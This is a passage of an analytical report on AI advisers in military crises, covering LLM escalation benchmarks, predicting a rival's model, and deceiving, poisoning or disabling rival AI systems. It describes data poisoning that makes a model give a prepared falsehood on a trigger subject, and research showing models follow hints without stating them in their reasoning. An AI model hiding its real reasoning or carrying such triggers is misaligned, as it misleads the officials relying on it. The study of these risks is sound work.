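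In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of its responses, and Zhipu's GLM most often, in 23 per cent. Almost all of these were threats, and the use of nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of any model's responses.

The researchers kept the scenario the same but changed which country was deciding. The average nuclear-option rate was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. This variation shouldn't be a problem for a guardian, because it knows who its rival is. Part of the variation also seems to come from published doctrine. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the responses written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

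An outsider will find it harder to anticipate how a rival frames a situation for its adviser. Jensen and colleagues added one sentence telling the models that the situation endangered the country's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The nuclear-option rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. Because they always added the two sentences together, the test can't separate the effect of danger from the effect of mentioning a strike. A worried officer could include both in a briefing that outsiders would not see.

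Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, tested changes to prompts that kept their meaning the same. They asked older models, four from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, to advise a president in their own words during a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. They scored the difference between answers on a scale from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. Replacing words in a text with synonyms typically scores 0.08, while changing its meaning typically scores 0.37. They counted a score of 0.25 or more as a real difference.

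In tests of OpenAI's models, researchers reworded the prompt in 20 equivalent ways and set the temperature to zero to remove most of the randomness. The answers still differed more than paraphrases of a single answer would, but rewording had less effect than repeating the identical question at the normal temperature. A second set of prompts, which changed the crisis, the country or the model's role, had larger effects, though different advice might well be right in those cases.

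The score also counts some differences between texts that an outsider could ignore. Two of GPT-4's answers to the same prompt scored 0.73. One recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops, while the other recommended faster delivery of automated defences and permission to use flares and sound cannons. Both began with diplomacy at the United Nations. A guardian that only needed to know whether the adviser would recommend an attack could treat the two answers as the same.

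### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues measured how much a model's answers vary when the model, its instructions and the prompt stay the same. They reshuffled the order of the options on each run, but in the escalation scenarios the models only slightly favored particular positions in the list.

| Model | All five answers agreed | Answers mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options |
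|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The figures are shares of escalation prompts. DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, the three models most likely to mix nuclear and non-nuclear answers, all belong to families named in Chinese military notices.

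All five answers agreed on 43 per cent of prompts. An outsider could be right more often than that, because four of the five agreed on another 24 per cent and three agreed on most of the rest. From those counts, a guardian that ran an exact copy of the rival's adviser once and expected the same answer would be right about two times in three. If it ran the copy many times and predicted the most common answer, it would still be wrong in roughly one crisis in five. Both estimates are for the best case, in which the guardian has the right model, instructions and briefing.

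This matters a good deal to someone planning a single signal, because the guardian sends its carriers once and the rival's staff may ask the adviser about them only once. If the adviser would call the deployment a bluff in 20 runs out of 100, the guardian can't know beforehand whether this will be one of the 20. Of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, 78 per cent came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. An outsider could learn from a copy that DeepSeek often suggests nuclear threats, but not whether it would suggest one this time.

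Averages are still useful for choosing between signals. Suppose the guardian tests two versions of its half-mobilisation on a copy of the rival's adviser, 1,000 times each. The copy classes the plain version as preparation for an attack 300 times, and a version with a public invitation to talks 150 times. The guardian still can't predict how the rival's adviser will class the move on the day, but it can halve the chance of the most dangerous misreading by choosing the second version. The signalling game relied only on averages of this kind.

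But the average has to come from a crisis like the current one. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A guardian that planned to offer talks should test that offer on the model rather than rely on the model's general reputation for restraint or on profiles like those from Payne's tournament.

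The rival can also make its adviser's answers more consistent. If the adviser gives one of two answers 80 per cent of the time, and the staff ask it five times and take the majority, they will get the more common answer 94 per cent of the time. Lowering the model's sampling temperature would help too. A staff that wanted reliable advice for its own use would have reason to do both, and this would make the adviser easier for outsiders to predict.

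The benchmark has a large gap for this purpose because models had to recommend a move from a fixed list, whereas a machine reader has to judge what someone else's move means. When the researchers added "None of the above" in a small check, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A real adviser that writes freely could therefore give advice that the benchmark's percentages don't cover.

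### Studying a copy

The strongest argument for predictability is that an outsider can get the same model. DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM have open-weight versions that anyone can download and run on their own computers. A guardian whose rival builds on one of these could secretly test the model as often as it liked. About 900 runs would be enough to measure a misreading rate of 30 per cent to within 3 percentage points. A foreign leader cannot be tested this way, because he would not agree to go through the same crisis hundreds of times and would remember the earlier rounds.

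The guardian could also change one detail of the briefing at a time, such as removing the tanker aircraft or putting the hospital ships to sea, and see how often the adviser's answer changed. Analysts of human leaders can only compare real crises, which differ in dozens of ways.

Predicting the rival's adviser is harder without knowing its configuration, but still worth trying. The guardian could write, say, 20 plausible set-ups, with different instructions, languages and briefing styles, and look for a signal that works in all of them. Suppose the adviser reads signal A correctly 90 per cent of the time in 12 of the set-ups but only 20 per cent of the time in the other eight, and reads signal B correctly 70 per cent of the time in all 20. If the guardian thinks the set-ups are equally likely, it should expect the adviser to read A correctly 62 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent. It should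 therefore choose B, even though A does better in 12 of the 20 set-ups.

This works only if the rival's real configuration resembles one of the 20 the guardian tried. The guardian will rarely find out whether it does, because the rival's adviser reports in private. A military that fine-tuned its model on secret records of past crises might have an adviser unlike any of the 20.

Access to a rival's model is also uneven. The models that the American military has adopted, such as Gemini and Claude, don't have open weights, so a foreign government can't download them, but it can query the public versions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. However, the public versions may differ from what an American command runs, and the company providing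 them can see the questions.

A guardian that didn't know which model its rival used might still hope that all models would behave alike, because they learn from much of the same text. Some are also trained on other models' outputs. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems.

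The benchmark gives little support to the hope that an outsider can predict a rival's adviser on escalation, where prediction matters most. Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of their eight models, and 27 pairs differed significantly on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether to start a nuclear weapons programme, because nearly every answer was no. The developer's nationality was also a poor guide, since GLM and ERNIE, the models with the highest and lowest nuclear-option rates, are both Chinese.

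A copy can also go out of date. Chinese laboratories release capable new models every few months, and a military that kept up with them would keep changing its adviser. The isolated networks in the Chinese notices might slow these changes, because someone has to install each new version by hand.

### Whether the stated reasons help

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A guardian with a copy of the adviser could read thousands of these and look for whatever seems to drive its verdicts. That works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

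Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer by slipping a hint about the answer into the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them, and that they can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A reader would mistake those later steps for the reasons behind a decision the model had already made.

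Models trained to reason at length do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison, limited to one kind of hint, in which three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for a different failure, in which a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument. Reasoning models were generally more faithful on this test too, but not entirely faithful.

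Reasoning also tends to be faithful when a model can't get the answer without it. An adviser working out from distances and fuel whether a fleet can arrive by Friday probably needs the steps it writes down. But a judgement that the guardian "seems irresolute" may not depend on any written step, and the guardian most wants to understand judgements of that kind.

Touchent's experiment on nuclear advice included a scenario where a strike was unnecessary. In the English runs of that scenario, Claude recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning used moral language, and in 11 of the 17 in which it didn't. The reasoning therefore helped predict the recommendation, but it may not have caused it, because the model produced both together. In Fitoussi's test with the swapped countries, reading Claude's stated reasons would not have exposed the bias.

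With open-weight models, an outsider can read the private reasoning as well as the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the two can diverge, and a rival's leader will probably see only the answer. It is safer to change the facts given to the model and see whether its answer changes. For example, if removing the tankers changes the verdict in half the runs, the verdict depends on them, whatever the model's stated reasons.

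### Predicting a leader instead

None of this shows that human leaders are easier to predict than AI advisers. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, less than a month before a spy plane photographed them there. Israeli military intelligence thought an Egyptian attack unlikely until hours before the war of October 1973 began. The United States was right in 2022, when it publicly warned for weeks that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. A few famous cases can't give a success rate to compare with the benchmark's figures.

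No one can measure how consistent a leader is, either. Kennedy faced the missile crisis once, so nobody knows whether he would have chosen a blockade all five times if he had faced it five times. Jensen and colleagues had no human baseline, and they note that even experts can disagree starkly about such scenarios. The 43 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that models are more erratic than presidents.

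Leaders are in some ways easier to study than AI advisers. A leader leaves decades of speeches and decisions, meets foreign diplomats, and can't be replaced overnight without anyone noticing, whereas a model can. A model has the advantage that outsiders can test it, but only if they have something close to the version the rival uses.

A guardian has to predict both what the adviser will report and what the leader will do with the report. If it gets the adviser right 80 per cent of the time, and the leader's reaction to that advice right 75 per cent of the time, it will get both right only 60 per cent of the time. If the leader has already made up his mind, the outcome may depend less on the adviser, and the guardian then faces the older problem of judging a person.

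## Informing, deceiving and disabling an adviser

A guardian that has learned how a rival's adviser interprets ships and speeches can use that knowledge to get a true message across, to plant a false one, or to stop the adviser working. Military writers often group all three under "counter-AI", but they affect the rival's leader quite differently.

Informing an adviser means giving it evidence, in a form it will register, to make its assessment more accurate. Deceiving it means giving it evidence to make its assessment wrong on a particular point. Disabling it means making it worse at assessing evidence of any kind, for instance by cutting its links or lowering its general accuracy.

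In the signalling game, informing the adviser raises *d*, the chance that it flags a real signal. An unresolved guardian that deceives the adviser raises its own chance of being flagged. Disabling the adviser brings *d* and the false-alarm rate *f* closer together, until a flag is no evidence of resolve. A leader who knows this and started with a belief of 0.2 will land every time. Wars rise from 2 per 100 crises with the sharp adviser to 20, because the guardian has disabled the adviser that conveyed its threats.

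### Hard cases

These definitions depend on what the sender wants the adviser to conclude, because true evidence can mislead. Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* points out that the Romans at Cannae in 216 BC could see virtually all of Hannibal's army. He beat them by shaping how they interpreted what they saw.

Suppose the guardian knows when satellites pass over its port and sends its carriers to sea an hour before one does. It has timed the departure to be seen, but the ships are real and are going where they seem to be going, so the guardian is informing the adviser. If the ships turned back once the satellite had passed, the same photograph would help deceive the adviser. A bluff is also deception, because the guardian uses real ships to mimic a resolve it doesn't have.

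The same act can inform an adviser on one question and deceive it on another. Suppose the guardian holds a genuine exercise with 20 ships and spreads them out to look like 40. The guardian is deceiving the adviser about the size of the exercise, but it may still be honest about its strength if it has 40 ships and would send them all in a war.

A public statement written to enter training data is harder to classify. If the guardian posts a speech under its own name truthfully saying that it will fight for the island, it informs whichever models later learn from the speech. This is slow, and the statement may be out of date by the time an adviser uses it. If the guardian posts the same speech under a thousand invented names, the words are still true, but the adviser may wrongly conclude that a thousand independent observers agree.

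ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes efforts by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found that popular chatbots cite websites linked to the network. This shows that the material reaches chatbots, but not that it has changed any military's assessment.

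Corrupted training data can deceive or disable an AI adviser. In April 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned about "AI poisoning", the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*. Some of the poisoning the ministry described disables a model by lowering its accuracy generally. Another kind deceives, because the model works normally until a particular subject comes up and then gives a prepared falsehood. The ministry feared that corrupted data would distort government decisions. An official who found such data might not be able to tell which kind it was.

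### Writing on how to counter algorithms

*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), an article for Defense One, describes how the PLA, China's military, prepares for what it calls "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025 its newspaper, PLA Daily, divided this warfare into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that attacking all three at once was the most reliable approach. Attacks on data mostly deceive an AI system, by making sensors report things that aren't there. Attacks on computing power disable the system by destroying or overloading equipment. Attacks on algorithms exploit a model's weaknesses and can do either.

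The article opens with an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert. Blue Force appeared to have destroyed Red Force's artillery. Then the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had lost more than half of its firing units. Red had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. Blue, using AI-assisted targeting, had fired at the decoys and given away its positions.

This is good evidence of what the PLA teaches and practises, but it mostly concerns finding targets. A decoy gun misleads an adviser about where a gun is, which matters once a war has begun, but it doesn't change an estimate of whether China would fight. Chinese procurement requests are more relevant to that estimate. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises research by three Georgetown University analysts, who found that the PLA is developing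 systems to manipulate how adversaries perceive a situation, and wants deepfake tools that could help.

Other countries' military writers have similar ideas. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data of rivals' AI systems. *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article by 張 in Taiwan's navy journal, recommends contaminating data and using decoys against China's AI wargaming and decision systems. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, suggests that Australia could lead in undermining the advantages of AI. In the CSIS crisis games, players who knew about the rival's AI leaned towards attacking its data processing and decision-making. So a government can find grounds in published work for suspecting that others plan to tamper with its adviser.

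### Anticipating an algorithm

To inform or deceive an adviser, a state has to anticipate how the adviser will respond. Phillips and Pohl (2021), in *Countering Intelligence Algorithms*, argue that intelligence agencies need a way to counter their rivals' algorithms, and that decision theory can help them develop one. Their version of decision theory includes behavioural economics, which studies how people's choices depart from the standard theory. They see it as a catalogue that people can consult when thinking about how they, or an adversary, make decisions.

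Such a catalogue would include loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. With the payoffs of the signalling game and a 20% chance of a fight, an adviser that weighs gains and losses equally would value landing at 0.2 and recommend it. An adviser that learned from cautious human analysts might count losses double, in which case it would value landing at −0.4 and recommend staying at home. The guardian needs to send a signal only in the first case.

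The guardian can't tell from the catalogue which entry applies to the adviser it faces. Phillips and Pohl are more cautious about forecasting in a later article, *Information, Uncertainty & Espionage* (2022). Decision theory makes an adversary's choice look predictable to anyone with a full list of its options and their possible outcomes. Western agencies failed to foresee the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and one common explanation is mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do. This implies that more careful analysts could have predicted the invasion, but Phillips and Pohl think such forecasts have severe limits.

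*Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, notes that researchers have tricked AI mostly in laboratories, where they controlled all the data and could inspect the system's inner workings. A military trying to deceive a rival's AI adviser would rarely have either advantage.

A failed signal also does the guardian more harm if it was false. If the adviser misses a true signal, the guardian has wasted the deployment. If the rival sees through a false one, it learns that the guardian tried to fool it, and perhaps that the guardian had nothing real to show. War on the Rocks calls a deception that the enemy sees through "worse than useless", and gives uncertainty about whether a deception will work as one reason commanders have often hesitated to try.

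### How tampering spoils honest signals

Successful deception can make later honest signals less convincing once others learn of it. Suppose the rival's leader suspects that the guardian has tampered with the sharp adviser so that it flags everything, and that resolved and unresolved guardians are equally likely to have done so. If the leader initially put the chance that the guardian was resolved at 0.2, a flag still deters unless the suspected chance of tampering exceeds about 70 per cent. If the leader started at 0.1, the limit is only 23 per cent. A reputation for tampering therefore does the most damage with leaders who already doubt the guardian's resolve. The real limits are probably lower, because an unresolved guardian has more to gain from tampering.

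A rival is more likely to believe a signal despite this kind of distrust if it can check the signal without relying on the adviser. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes a precedent from arms control. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had the same first stage, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, so they didn't have to rely on Moscow's word. Likewise, the guardian could sail its carriers past the rival's own patrol boats, but it has no similar way to check whether the adviser has registered them.

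But some deception doesn't spoil honest signals. Suppose the guardian has 10 missile launchers on the island and openly says that it has added 30 decoys. The rival's adviser can't tell which are real. If the rival has 10 missiles, each able to destroy one target, it should expect to hit only two or three real launchers. The guardian has deceived the adviser about where the launchers are, but the rival's leader correctly believes that most would survive an attack. The Taiwanese article raises a related concern, that Chinese AI will find forces that Taiwan has hidden so that they survive.

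### Governments that doubt their own advisers

Fear of manipulation can make an AI adviser less useful even when nobody has tampered with it. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, partly because adversaries may compromise the systems. Chinese military writers want commanders to be sceptical. In April 2025, according to Defense One, PLA Daily warned that commanders can become dependent on technology. It proposed adding deception to simulations so that officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice.

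This training should make the PLA harder to deceive, but it could also lead officers to dismiss accurate warnings. In 100 crises, the sharp adviser correctly flags 18 resolved guardians. If sceptical officers dismiss three in ten of those flags, the rival will land in about five more crises where the guardian will fight, raising the number of wars from 2 to about 7.

In practice, automation bias may make commanders less sceptical, and the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* argues that the legal and career consequences of a wrong choice make them defer to AI even more. If so, both manipulation and honest signals are more likely to influence them.

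A government also needs something to fall back on if it stops trusting its adviser. The Georgetown analysts think China is pursuing AI decision aids partly because its leaders don't trust their own chain of command. If those leaders came to doubt the AI as well, they would have to choose between two sources they distrusted, perhaps during a crisis.

### Malfunction, attack or preparation for war

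The fullest treatment of these risks is RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by its European branch for the British Foreign Office. It uses five scenarios to explore how attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure could affect relations between states. The scenarios illustrate what could go wrong but don't measure how likely it is.

RAND concludes that if Britain's AI systems merely seem vulnerable to attack, both adversaries and allies will find British defence less credible. In the island example, a rival that thought it could blind the guardian's systems would take the guardian's threats less seriously, and the ally might too. RAND also thinks attacks on AI systems may favour the side on the offensive.

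Governments may struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, because AI systems are fragile enough to fail without an enemy's help. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article doesn't blame tampering, but an American official would have had good reason to wonder who had supplied the data.

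False alarms like this predate AI. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North American air defence, and aircraft took off in response. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* reports that built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, but warns that AI could make such checks harder. If one system summarises an invented missile strike, another puts the summary in a briefing and a third cites the briefing, an officer may see three reports that seem to confirm one another.

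An attack on an adviser is especially alarming because a state planning to strike first would want to blind its enemy. *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), from the Dutch research centre HCSS, lists deceiving an adversary's surveillance and disabling its early warning among the tasks of a strategic offensive.

Suppose the rival puts the chance of an imminent attack at 2 per cent, and then its warning system fails. It expects such a failure 90 per cent of the time before an attack and 5 per cent of the time otherwise, whether through a fault or some lesser interference. It should now put the chance of an attack at about 27 per cent. If the system failed 20 per cent of the time when no attack was coming, the figure would be only about 8 per cent. An unreliable system makes each failure less alarming, but it also makes a real attacker's sabotage easier to mistake for a harmless failure.

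Shared systems add to the danger. RAND warns that an attack on conventional command systems could accidentally hit nuclear ones, because the two are entangled. Help Net Security notes that the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, includes work on incorporating nuclear command into the strategy. A guardian trying only to stop the rival's adviser from planning a landing might therefore cut a link that also carries nuclear warnings. Civilians also own much of the computing and telecommunications that armed forces rely on, according to RAND's companion study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026).

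The culprit might also be a third party. RAND thinks non-state groups will be able to attack AI systems too, which makes it harder to know whom to blame. Forged evidence can reach leaders directly. According to *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, a fake video in 2023 convinced some people that Vladimir Putin had announced full mobilisation. A rival that believed a similar video of the guardian's president would be responding to a signal the guardian never sent.

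The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that using AI in an attack neither raises nor lowers the nuclear threshold, because governments respond to the target, the damage and the casualties. When workshop participants considered an AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region, most favoured responding with diplomacy and electronic warfare. A drone attack leaves visible damage for a government to judge, but if a warning system stops working, there may be no damage to see, and the government has to guess what will come next. The study also accepts that interference with complex AI systems can be hard to distinguish from failure.

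RAND recommends backup systems, reviews after serious incidents, clear red lines and ways for adversaries to communicate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University similarly calls for better communication between China and the United States about major AI incidents in Tsinghua CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. Such communication would help most with honest mistakes. But a guardian that had attacked the rival's adviser would deny it just as firmly as one that hadn't, and a government that admitted its own system had malfunctioned would reveal the kind of weakness that RAND thinks damages credibility.

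### What the leader ends up believing

If the guardian prevents a landing by crashing the AI adviser that plans the rival's landings, it has delayed the rival without deterring it. The rival's leader still thinks the island is worth taking and will try again once engineers have repaired the system.

If the guardian makes the adviser report a fleet that doesn't exist, the leader expects the losses from a landing to be too high. That is deterrence in the ordinary sense, but it lasts only until the leader learns that the fleet isn't there, for example because a fishing boat sails through its reported position. The leader may then conclude that the guardian faked a fleet because it had no real one to send, and be more willing to land than before.

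The case for aiming threats at an adviser therefore holds only if influencing the adviser leaves the leader with a true belief about the consequences of a landing. If the guardian sends real ships that it is prepared to use, and presents them so that the adviser recognises what they are, the leader can send a plane to confirm that they are there.

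## Crisis stability when both sides use advisers

If the rival answers the guardian's carriers by moving its own forces, the guardian's leader must interpret that move and may also consult an AI adviser. One side may then misread a move and respond in a way that the other side misreads in turn. The danger depends on crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking or escalating first.

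Suppose two nuclear-armed states would each lose 100 units if the other struck first. If one state could destroy much of the enemy's arsenal by striking first, the retaliation would be weaker, and it would lose only 60. A leader who waits loses 100 if the enemy attacks and nothing if it doesn't, so striking first makes sense only if the chance of an attack is above 60 per cent. If most of the enemy's missiles would survive, the state might lose 95 by striking first, and the chance would have to be above 95 per cent. AI advisers can change a leader's estimates of both the chance of an attack and how much a first strike would achieve.

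In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) says it is too early to measure these effects and finds logical arguments on both sides. The literature therefore consists mostly of proposed mechanisms, each depending on the advisers having particular strengths or faults.

### Better information

The most hopeful argument draws on Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Because war is destructive, there is usually a peaceful settlement that both sides should prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both.

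Suppose two states dispute waters worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 55 from fighting, and no division of the waters gives both that much. If their advisers persuade each side that its chance is only 60 per cent, each expects 45, and a roughly equal split leaves both better off than war.

This works only if the advisers bring the two sides' estimates closer together. An adviser with good information about its own side's secret weapons and poor information about the enemy's could push the estimates further apart. The argument also fits conventional crises better than nuclear ones, because two nuclear powers mostly disagree about who will back down, and an adviser can't measure resolve the way it can count ships. Fearon also argued that states may fight even when they agree about the facts, because neither can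 trust the other to keep to a settlement.

### Time for second thoughts

A War on the Rocks essay on Schelling argues that speed and shortened decision-making increase the role of chance in crises and create new ways for them to escalate unintentionally. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information.

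But as Horowitz points out, an adviser that recognises a missile launch sooner could give the leader more time to think. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the staff need 12 to assess the warning, and an order to retaliate takes 8 to reach the forces. The leader then has 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, the leader has 20. With a missile that arrives in 15 minutes, the leader would have 5 minutes with AI and none without it.

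The adviser must save time, and commanders must let the leader use that time rather than demand an earlier answer. In a conventional crisis, leaders usually have hours or days, and most of the pressure to hurry comes from competition. Horowitz describes how fear of a very fast conventional defeat could push a state towards launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the enemy's have landed, or towards letting local commanders fire without asking permission. He also notes that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat may change less than the theory implies.

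### Forecasts that make escalation look controllable

In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) worries more about leaders' confidence than about speed. He argues that AI could persuade leaders that an enemy's nuclear forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. Better systems might not solve this, since he expects an AI that makes fewer routine errors to be more convincing when it does mislead.

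Small errors in an adviser's estimates can make a strike look much more likely to succeed than it is. If an adviser estimates a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of an enemy's 20 missile launchers, and the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 36 per cent. A reckless leader might take that gamble. But if the true figure for each launcher is 80 per cent, the chance of destroying all 20 is about 1 per cent, and the leader should expect four to survive.

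Calabria's danger requires an overconfident adviser and a leader who can't tell. Both are plausible in nuclear crises, because there is no record of past nuclear wars to check forecasts against. In conventional wars, commanders can compare predictions with results and correct them, but leaders may also act on a bad forecast more readily because they expect to survive the mistake. The leader's character matters too. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that authoritarian leaders have more freedom to act on biases such as overconfidence.

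Other analysts want more AI advice on escalation. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that AI's main effect is to help people think differently about escalation and bargaining. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate, while keeping people fully involved in launch decisions. Calabria's worry applies less to this kind of work in peacetime, when analysts can compare many forecasts and nobody has to act on one right away.

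### Finding hidden forces

Missile submarines and mobile launchers make a first strike unattractive because an enemy can't find them all. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, warns that AI combined with better sensors could locate submarines and so make a disarming strike more tempting.

Horowitz doubts that AI will make it easy to destroy an enemy's mobile launchers and submarines. To destroy the launchers, an attacker has to track all of them at once, send their positions to its own forces and hit them before they move. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes. To find submarines, the attacker would need a vast number of sensors, with better batteries, communications and AI.

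Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can also help the side that is hiding its nuclear forces, by producing decoys and false data that confuse the other side's sensors. Even if he is right, deception preserves stability only if the hiding side trusts it to work. A government that wrongly thinks the enemy has found its submarines will still feel pressure to use its missiles before it loses them.

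Conventional forces are easier to find than submarines because airfields don't move and carriers are large. Better sensing may therefore make a conventional first strike more attractive well before it threatens submarines. Horowitz concludes that a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate will largely determine how it uses AI. He thinks confident states will take fewer risks with it, while states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate.

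### What Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles would arrive within 20 minutes. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Accounts differ about what he did next. According to Horowitz, Petrov reported a malfunction, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group, writes that he did not pass the alert on.

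In a 2026 article in the IISS journal *Survival*, Nathan Orlando uses the case to argue that people have prevented nuclear war by departing from procedure. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian news summary of the article, also recounts an alarm of 5 October 1960, when a radar in Greenland detected the Moon rising over Norway and reported a Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty.

According to Orlando, Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Invented numbers can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 per cent. Suppose also that the system would detect 99 per cent of real attacks but raise a false alarm on one peaceful night in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of an attack would be about 91 per cent. But if only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half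 of false alarms would show so few, the chance would fall to about 17 per cent.

An AI adviser could make the same calculation if its designers had thought to include the size of an attack, but they would have had more trouble anticipating a false alarm caused by the Moon. Lin gives another example, from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer. He thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. A realistic tape produces the same data as an attack, so someone had to look beyond the sensors to recognize the error.

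Orlando's argument is therefore strongest when the adviser sees only sensor data and the staff has no other source. NTI (2025), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, interviewed 32 experts for a report prompted by the concern that a human in the loop may not be enough if AI makes the human's information unreliable. A person checking the machine may not help much either. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people with no aid.

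The famous cases are also a biased sample, because in them the person who doubted the machine was right. By contrast, the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification and shot down an airliner. Conventional crises usually give officers more time to find a second source, but an officer may also fear acting on a false alarm less than Petrov did.

### Which jobs to give an adviser

In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that adding AI to the nuclear chain of command brought opportunities and risks. Their reassessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), reports that work continues on matters such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks, though the Pentagon gives priority to other uses of AI. Scharre and Depp see China's 2024 statement on human control as a valuable first step that leaves much to do.

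Military AI used only for non-nuclear purposes can still add to the nuclear danger, because a conventional crisis can become a nuclear one. SIPRI (2025) warns that such uses may affect the risk of nuclear escalation. An AI adviser with no connection to a nuclear system can help start a war by misreading an aircraft carrier's movements.

Lin proposes judging each use of AI separately. He considers a use less risky if:

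- mistakes would do little harm
- companies are already developing something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can check it against clear facts
- the rest of the system works without it
- someone can limit the damage if it fails.

Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions. Estimating a rival's intent in a crisis fails at least three of them, because a mistake could start a war, there may be little time to review the answer, and nobody can verify what the rival's leader is thinking. Lin gives judging intent as an example of a task that doesn't suit AI. By his criteria, estimating intent is one of the worst uses of AI in a crisis, though it would be less risky in peacetime, when analysts could test the estimates against later events.

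### An alert and its answer

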